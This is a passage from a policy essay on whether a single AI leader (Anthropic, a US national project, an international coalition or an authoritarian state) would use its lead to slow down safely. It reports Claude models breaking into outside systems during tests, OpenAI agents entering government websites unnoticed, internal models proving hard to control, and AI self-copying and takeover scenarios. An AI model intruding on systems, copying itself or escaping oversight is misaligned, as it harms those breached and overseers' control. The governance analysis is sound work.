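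This policy turns the single-leader argument into a company commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and even then only until it changes its mind again. The first half of the condition may already hold, because Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The second half almost certainly does not, because OpenAI is at most a few months behind and Google DeepMind attributes the latest jump in its Gemini models to self-improvement. A company can also rarely know what its rivals have built but not released, so "clear evidence" of a lead might never arrive, even if the lead were real.

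### Six weeks

Anthropic slowed down a little in late 2026, although this promise did not require it to. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted it, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

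In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control, it adds 84 days in total. Amodei would like the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, but he has not adopted that figure for Anthropic alone.

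Six weeks is also less than the two to nine months that Greenblatt thought a leading company acting alone might have. But with OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic may have used up much of its lead. Amodei makes the same point when he calls the delay very substantial for this race. This is mixed news for the corporate case. Anthropic was willing to give up time without being forced to, but it gave up only a little because companies have so little to give.

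A company could go further without permanently giving up the frontier to its rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one developer announce a halt to its capability research, move the researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. A failed two-month attempt would set the company back about two months. This answers much of Anthropic's argument about competition, which treats a lone pause as necessarily permanent. Irving admits that deciding to resume would be awkward, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether others were following.

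### Investors, critics and staff

Longer pauses would cost a lot of money. Anthropic's November 2 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They fall due over time and revenue is growing quickly, but the company has in effect bet that the growth will continue. On November 19 it raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The money would help Anthropic survive a pause, but the new shareholders presumably do not want one.

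The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which now has more than 1,000 signatories. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". "Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss. Twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's record in general terms. He conceded many mistakes, but wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

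On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies' internal models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

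The corporate version of the argument assumes that staff notice warning signs and that executives believe them. The report is good evidence that staff notice the signs, and the delay announced six days later is some evidence that executives believe them. But skilled staff have not prevented accidents. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had misconfigured the tests and left the models connected to the internet. A single leader would have the same staff making the same kinds of mistakes, but with more powerful models and fewer competitors able to spot the mistakes.

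### Could a company stay in charge?

The argument so far assumes that the company keeps making the decisions. The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in mid-2026 showed that the US government can override a company's decisions even when its lead is small. A company that was years ahead would have far more reason to expect intervention, since it might be able to overpower the state. Amodei counts a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use powerful AI to dominate the world, and a government that took this risk seriously would be unlikely to leave decisions about the technology to the company's board.

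A company in the lead would also need the government's help. It could lose its lead if someone stole its model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model), which are a target for the best foreign intelligence services. Anthropic cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop those services is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. Officials who provided that help would learn what the company had built, and they could attach conditions.

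Amodei is asking for some of this control. Under the law he proposes, a government agency could lengthen the waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. A full takeover would go much further. Anthropic's staff, safety methods and trained models might all carry over, but people it did not choose, whose priorities could be quite different, would decide how to use the lead.

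A company could put this off by keeping its best models secret. Officials and anyone else who might restrain it would then not know how far ahead it was. Staff at both companies are already debating, for safety reasons, whether future frontier models should stay internal.

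## Would a single democratic government use a lead well?

If the US government took over decisions from the leading AI company, it would have the company's lead as well as powers that no company has. Supporters think those powers are safest in a democracy, because courts can restrain the people who hold them and voters can replace them. No democracy has run a frontier AI project, so the evidence comes from proposals for one, older secret projects, and how the government dealt with AI companies in 2026.

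### The case for a national project

Unlike Anthropic's directors and trustees, an elected government has a mandate to make decisions that affect everyone. It also has the intelligence services whose help a company would need to protect its models from foreign spies.

A government can also stop its domestic competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that companies let themselves weaken their safety rules if a less careful rival gets ahead. A government project could set a single standard for when to pause, with no American rival to undercut it. The legal basis might be the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the supply of essential goods. Read literally, the Act would let the government take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model,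 though legal experts dispute whether this would work in practice.

Most advocates have been more interested in defence against autocracies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its first owner complete dominance, so a coalition of democracies led by the United States had to build it before China did. He hoped that the American constitution would keep the winner's power in check. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That is a plan for getting a lead, but the single-leader argument also needs a plan for slowing down afterwards.

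In January 2026, Amodei made a more guarded version of the case, arguing that if the United States and its democratic allies became predominant in powerful AI, they could defend themselves against autocracies and limit the abuses autocracies commit with it. But when he ranked the actors he feared might misuse AI to seize power, he put democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. AI tools need few people to run them, so a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

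None of these proposals has produced a national project. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the idea was gaining influence in US politics but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Nearly two years later, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation by private companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true. Amodei has turned to legislation. According to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader in September 2026.

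### One Western project instead of several

In their Forethought analysis of centralisation, Davidson and Hadshar asked what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. The government would have to merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leader. They expect this to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. A merger would also end some useful competition, since companies look for flaws in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

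A merger could help or hurt the West in the race with China. Pooling Western computing power might speed up the work and lengthen the lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But a merger could also add bureaucracy and reduce innovation, and China might speed up in response.

A democratic government might not use even a longer lead to slow down. If it had created the project to beat China, pausing would be politically harder when pausing was most valuable. This is a serious problem for the democratic version of the argument, because beating China is also the reason most likely to persuade a democracy to build the project.

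Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also face little commercial pressure to sell its best models, so people outside it would have much weaker AI than people inside. And a single project could be closer to the White House than each of several companies could, because there is only one president.

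They tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good, but insist that nobody should be confident either way. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate, lower than many people's, that misaligned AI has less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They also assume that the government could protect several companies from theft and regulate the race between them. If either task proved too hard, the case for one project would be stronger.

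### What their readers replied

One reader objected that every extra project adds another chance of a fatal mistake, even if nobody is racing. The authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that one responsible company could share its solution with the rest.

Which point matters more depends on whether the world needs only one project to succeed or needs all of them to. Suppose each project independently has a 40 percent chance of building a safe AGI. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent, but the chance that all five succeed is only 1 percent. With one project, both chances are 40 percent. Several projects are therefore much better if a safe AGI can protect everyone from unsafe ones, and much worse if it can't. The reader thinks it can't, because people are easy to kill and to threaten. One author thinks that for the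 next few years a good project would help more than a bad one would harm, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons.

The same reader applied similar arithmetic to theft. If spies had a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model and a 33 percent chance at each of three smaller projects, they would have a 70 percent chance of stealing at least one of the three models. To match the single project's overall risk, each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 21 percent. The authors answered that what matters is whether security is good enough, and that the government could probably give two to five projects very strong protection.

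A single project would also be easier to stop, since fewer people would have to agree, and the authors accept that it may be much easier. It could also spend months investigating a warning sign without falling behind a domestic rival. Other readers doubted that the project would be run well. One argued that it would probably have worse management than the best of several competing companies. Another predicted that President Trump would appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them.

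In a later exchange, one author had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. On that view, some mergers among American developers might make sense, but a monopoly still would not.

### Secrecy against accountability

A national project would have to keep its models and methods secret to protect its lead. Voters, journalists and judges could not correct problems hidden from them, so the project would escape much of the scrutiny that makes a democracy more trustworthy than other leaders.

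Outsiders have already found problems that insiders missed. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen reports that the company did not notice the intrusions and that researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered them. Independent researchers could not do the same for a classified project unless they were given access.

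Secrecy can also keep a mistaken belief about the race from being corrected. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. The project had accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. Some of its scientists objected to dropping the bomb on Japan, but the only scientists with a formal say were four physicists on a panel whose advice was not binding. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite its secrecy.

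The US government faced a smaller version of this conflict in 2026. A White House order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and the administration kept the framework confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish it. The government has a good reason to hide the details of some tests, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules about who reviews a model and what happens if it fails.

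The Defense Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the passages that would endanger national security. An AI project could adopt the same compromise, but the public would then depend on a few people with security clearances to recognise a problem and act on it.

### Who would enforce the safeguards?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a national project should exist. She proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

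| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Technical staff report dangerous capabilities quickly to the project's leaders, and can dissent anonymously |
| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run briefly; longer pauses need more senior approval |
| Board | Civilian experts decide whether the project may train a larger model or use a new one in its research |
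| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors look for gaps in the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe before each stage |
| Scenario planning | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and prepares for theft, threats of war and a coup inside the project |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future treaty |
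| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work |

The board matters most because it could block each major stage. Before a stage began, the technical teams would have to show that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. The board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, one of her models, is weaker because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

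Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She accepts this, but a government that had set out to win a race would face great pressure to change the rules rather than pause.

These safeguards would work better against a careless manager than against a president. If Congress copied Hastings-Woodhouse's nuclear models, the president would nominate the board's members, subject to Senate approval. She suggests that stopping a coup inside the project might require military intervention, but the president commands the armed forces, so this would not help if the president were part of the coup. She leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal.

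Legal independence may not be enough to protect the watchdogs. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and that June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which she also uses as a model. Congress could cut the project's funding and courts could order officials to obey the board, but both would need time and information. Staff could supply the information if the law protected them. The law currently protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

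### Could a successful project end democracy?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project to build superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. Its supporters assume that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of other great powers. Such an AI could also defeat any opposition at home, giving the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would be far easier, and democracy would survive only if those people were both competent and willing to preserve it. A race makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

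The argument depends on how powerful the AI would be. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the supporters' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over China. Supporters cannot easily drop this assumption, because without it there is much less reason to rush into a national project.

They can reply that a democracy should write limits into the project before anyone has the power to ignore them. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, against AI-powered abuses such as mass surveillance. He also wants more than a handful of people to have their "fingers on the button" of any drone army, perhaps with oversight from outside the executive branch. Katzke and Futerman say the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal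 orders. They doubt that a project in a race would have time to work out how to make an AI do this.

Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a plan that convinces them, and they ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Part of the answer might be to limit the project's power. In one of their designs, a single project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and more than five private companies would then adapt the models and sell access to them. In another, which keeps several developers, the leader would have to sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

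Limits of this kind are harder to ignore than a written rule, because other organisations would have powerful AI of their own. But these limits work by narrowing the leader's advantage, so the better a national project protects democracy this way, the less it resembles the dominant leader its supporters wanted.

### Washington's record in 2026

The single-leader argument also depends on the government putting safety ahead of speed. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that joined. The document encourages companies to control their models during training, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor.

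The signatories called the commitment "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. The reports go to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg explained is the company's own board. On the same day, Trump issued an order that does not mention risk but tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their documents.

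In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the pledge a positive step in many ways, though it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. It may well lead to audits that would not otherwise have happened. Officials might also be stricter with their own project, since they would be blamed if it failed. Still, Trump signed the pledge days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into his government's websites, and he chose a response with no means of enforcement.

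Some members of Congress want much more. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

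These bills would let the government stop dangerous domestic projects without owning a project itself. Supporters of centralisation claim the power to stop such projects as one of its main advantages. If Congress passed a strong version of these bills, it would have less reason to create a national project. A Congress that cannot pass one seems unlikely to write strict limits for a national project that the president wanted.

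The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon had a democratic argument, since elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces act within the law. But the law may be out of date. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to work out most citizens' loyalties. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate organisation with other customers, whereas engineers in a national project would work for the people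 giving the orders.

An election could bring in a more careful president, but perhaps not before powerful AI arrives. Trump's term runs until January 2029. If powerful AI arrives as early as Amodei thinks it might, anyone who wants the US government to lead is in practice choosing to have the Trump administration lead.

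## Would an international body be a safer leader?

If several governments ran the leading AI project together, no president or chief executive could decide alone how to use it. This is the main attraction of an international body. The case for one depends on the record of organisations that shared other technologies and on proposals, which differ a great deal in how much control they would really share.

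### Four designs

The most inclusive design is a project open to all states, perhaps under the United Nations. Its rules are the least settled. Every state could have one vote, as in the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or members could decide by consensus, which would let any one of them block a decision.

A coalition of democracies would be smaller. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty for one. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later with less influence. Members would need the project's approval for any very large training run of their own. This would give the project a monopoly, at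 least for a while, so it could pause for a few months at a time.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Washington would make the decisions after consulting the others.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave AGI development to one or more companies. People and governments worldwide could buy shares in these companies, and the host country, probably the United States, would regulate them.

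| Design | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | Every member, equally or by some formula | The body, whose staff come from many countries | A majority, or any one member if each stage needs consensus |
| Coalition of democracies | Members, in proportion to their stakes; the US has 52 percent | Each founding member holds part of the encrypted weights | The US by ordinary majority; founding members' leaders also have access to kill switches |
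| Allied partnership | Nobody formally; the US government decides | The project, in US data centres; licensed organisations in allied countries might get copies | The US government |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, some with far more votes per share | The company, perhaps with assets in several countries | The company or its host government, and possibly a group of foreign governments |

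Bostrom describes how governments could share the power to halt a project. Each country in a group would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the project. Forethought's kill switches would serve the same purpose, though Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept them. A milder version would let each founding member destroy only the chips it owned.

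### How a project could become a government

These rules could matter far more than an ordinary agency's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world without anyone planning it.

If developers can make an AI follow a chosen set of principles, someone has to choose the principles and settle unclear cases. The obvious candidate is the AI project's governing board, which would then control the AI and any later systems the project built. A large enough intelligence explosion would soon turn that AI into superintelligence. Unless others quickly stopped it, the project might then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. The project could then decide whether to hand power back, for instance by giving the AI's weights to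 political leaders.

In their discussion note *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) treat the idea that an international AI project could become a world government as a possibility that deserves attention, not as a forecast. For that to happen, AI progress would have to be very fast, continue for a long time and happen mostly inside the project. If competitors caught up within months, the project's board would have a valuable product but would not govern the world.

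An international project may give its members more control over one another but give everyone else less control over the project. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights. They would find a consortium harder to restrain, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain. A company is the least likely of the three to end up governing, because its own government has far more force and can take it over first.

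### Why a coalition, and why democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar draw several tentative conclusions from this scenario. They want governments to lead the project because corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. They also expect a government to take over a private project eventually, and want to avoid a hasty takeover without allies.

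They want several governments to share control because one of them might turn authoritarian. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four such leaders all had to agree, the chance would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 0.16 percent. The calculation assumes that the four leaders' intentions are independent, although political movements often spread between countries. Adding just a 5 percent chance that one movement captured all four governments would raise the total to about 5 percent, some thirty times as high. One reader of the note made a related objection: citizens often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so an alliance of democracies could behave like a single electorate with a single point of failure. The calculation also assumes that all four leaders have a veto. With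 52 percent of the votes, an American president could make many decisions alone.

A global democracy would represent more people than a coalition. But the United States would have to give up so much power that it would probably refuse, and MacAskill and Hadshar fear that pressing for a global democracy could lead Washington to act alone. They also think moral diversity increases much more when many millions of voters replace one ruler than when the rest of the world is added.

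MacAskill and Hadshar's most controversial argument is that a global democracy could be more authoritarian than a smaller coalition. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents thought that the military or a strong leader would govern their country well. In the eight countries most likely to join an international project, 31 percent agreed. The gap is large, but we can infer little from it about how a global project would behave, because governments would run the project, not survey respondents. MacAskill and Hadshar name India, Brazil and Indonesia from the survey, but not China or Russia. The 64 percent therefore partly reflects opinion in other democracies, and does not measure opinion in the most powerful autocracies that a coalition would exclude from founding membership. Even in the eight likely members, 31 percent is a large enough minority to help an authoritarian win an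 election.

If every person had a vote, a country could take control after AGI by increasing its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with children raised by robots. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance. They would give larger countries more votes, because with one vote per country, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is one reason they want the first arrangement to be temporary.

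Countries outside the project would need a share of the benefits and believable promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise the prospect of a world government would give them good reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack.

MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the chance of a de facto world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be. A government-led project might still be worse overall, because governments face fewer checks than companies and might be less competent at preventing loss of control. Forethought's treaty proposal goes further and tentatively favours an international project over the realistic alternatives. Its author has since become more hesitant, and now thinks it more likely that the intelligence explosion will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

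### The satellite precedent

Forethought modelled its treaty on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement.

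Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. COMSAT also managed the network. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent of the votes beyond the American share, so the United States had to persuade some Europeans. For matters such as budgets and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

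In return for its early dominance, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, and it did. The new terms took effect in 1973, after the network had reached every continent. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to transfer management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. This is an example of a dominant country sharing some control over a strategic technology and later giving up more.

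However, everyone involved had expected America's technological advantage to shrink. In an AGI project, the strongest member's advantage might grow instead, giving it less reason each year to give up power. Forethought accepts that growing dominance could make the United States less willing to make the same trade. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. The draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI to settle the permanent rules, or until 2045 if that comes first. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, those five years would bring fifty years' worth of change, and the other members might have nothing left to bargain with.

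Another difference is that military uses of AGI could not be kept separate from civilian ones. Armed forces built their own satellite systems for secret communications, which kept the most sensitive work out of Intelsat, but the same AGI model could run a factory or plan a war. Governments had also developed much of the satellite technology, whereas private companies own almost all advanced AI chips. The allies are in a stronger position, however, because the United States barely needed their technology in the 1960s but now relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips.

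Intelsat showed that countries can build a valuable technology together, but it is least informative about safety, which is what the single-leader argument is about. Its members wanted satellites as soon as possible and never had to decide whether to stop for a year because the next one might be too dangerous to launch.

### Two rival answers

Belfield doubts that Washington would accept formal voting, because the allies might outvote it or block decisions. He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, an American programme in which allies share the costs and get access in tiers. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. His proposed AI partnership would start with a pilot cluster and one frontier training run, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

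The allies' influence would come from their ability to complain and to leave. The United States would want their money, chips, researchers and energy, which they could in theory use for a project of their own. Belfield does not find the threat to leave very credible, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for allies who rely on consultation. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no say in its decisions, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

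Bostrom objects that new international projects would be slow to set up and need enormous public funding. Company law and property rights already exist, and investors trust them. In one version of his model, governments help a single company get far ahead, while foreign governments, including America's rivals, may each buy up to perhaps 20 percent of it. Powerful people in many countries would then lose money if Washington seized the company or a rival sabotaged it. In 2025, Bostrom thought the AI industry already roughly resembled this model, and Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026 brought it a little closer.

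He also argues that shareholding would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is slightly less unequal than the 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned.

But the comparison covers ownership, not control. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote and a class C share has 1,000. If one share in a thousand were class C and the rest class A, the class C holders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely spread, but founders and early investors have an obvious reason to want them concentrated.

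The model also depends on the host government not interfering. Bostrom suggests that the United States could promise not to nationalise the company, and that the company could keep some data centres abroad in case the government broke that promise. After US export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in 2026, a foreign investor might reasonably doubt such a promise.

### Delay, leaks and domination

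Bostrom expects it could take years or decades to build an international agency with real power over AI. Intelsat was unusually quick, but it still took two years to get from an act of Congress to an agreement, and five more to cover the globe. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, even that would be too slow. Forethought proposes starting with a few close allies, postponing the hardest questions and having a draft ready in case a crisis suddenly changes the politics. This would save time, but most of the world would join only after the founders had made the most important decisions.

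Once a project is running, the danger of deadlock depends on what happens when the members disagree. Under Forethought's proposal, they could not deploy a model without two-thirds of the votes, so a deadlock would delay deployment, which is usually safer. But training a more powerful model is not on the proposal's list of major decisions, so the United States could approve it alone, provided it complied with a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had supported. The coalition might therefore argue for months about releasing one model while the United States trained the next.

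The draft treaty would also make domination easier than its author probably intended. New members and companies could buy 23 percent of the project, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought the full 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. Forethought's summary of the plan prevents the United States from deciding alone by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text omits this requirement. Forethought defends the American majority on the grounds that the United States would not accept less, and that the other countries would have even less influence over a purely American project.

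More members also give spies more people and places to target. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, though Belfield points out that several of the others were Americans. Belfield would keep the computing clusters in the United States and let its security services protect them. Forethought would put half of the computing power in other founding countries, so that Washington could not seize it all, and would divide the encrypted weights among the founders. Dividing the weights would protect stored copies, but a data centre needs usable weights while it runs a model, so each site that gives the allies some control over the project would also have to be defended.

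A member that disagreed with the project could leave. Its departure would matter most early on, while the project still needed its chips or money, and much less once the United States had enough chips of its own. A country that left and trained a large model without permission would lose its good standing, and the treaty would exclude it from all AI-related trade. Under Bostrom's model, unhappy shareholders could sell their shares, but the votes would pass to the buyers. If the project had become a world government, its opponents could not escape it by moving abroad.

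Apart from delay and leaks, most of these problems would leave the coalition much like an American national project with some foreign investors. A coalition is therefore probably at least as accountable as a national project, and more accountable if the allies can keep a working veto after the United States no longer needs them. Whether any added accountability is worth the extra delay and greater risk of theft depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

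### China's organisation

China has been building an international body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on November 6. Three days later, Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. China is still working to get it running.

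So far, WAICO is not a candidate to lead in AI. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European standards project in China, describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Their priorities are training, technical cooperation and support for the United Nations, with an emphasis on developing countries. They do not include building a frontier model, so WAICO has no model weights to control or training runs to halt.

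Any state may join China's organisation, but the membership follows familiar political lines. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have signed. None of Forethought's nine proposed founders was among the 37 members that SESEC listed in August. If the organisation and a Western coalition both built advanced AI, the two international projects would compete, as Intelsat once competed with the Soviet Union's much smaller Intersputnik.

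A single project for all states would require both the United States and China to give up their own projects. Bostrom considers this a remote prospect, and Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed even though only the United States had the bomb at the time.

An international body could also supervise AI without building any. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will defect if they expect others to. On this view, the United States and China need a way to verify that the other side is slowing down and a witness they both trust, but not a common ruler. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents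 the world's population and is independent of governments and AI companies. It would never have to hold a model's weights, but it could work only if both governments let inspectors see what their developers were doing.

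## Would an authoritarian state be more likely to lose control of AI?

An authoritarian state that led in AI could use obedient systems to oppress people. It could also lose control of the systems, which would endanger its own rulers as much as anyone else. These dangers are separate because how a government treats people doesn't determine how carefully it handles AI. The evidence that China would have more AI accidents is much less settled, though people who fear Chinese rule may assume it would.

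### Bad news and the people who carry it

Loss of control would probably begin with warning signs that only a few engineers could see, such as a model copying itself somewhere nobody had authorised. Someone would have to report the signs, and people with the power to stop the project would have to believe the report. In an autocracy, an official who passes on bad news may lose a promotion or go to prison, so officials at every level have a reason to soften the message.

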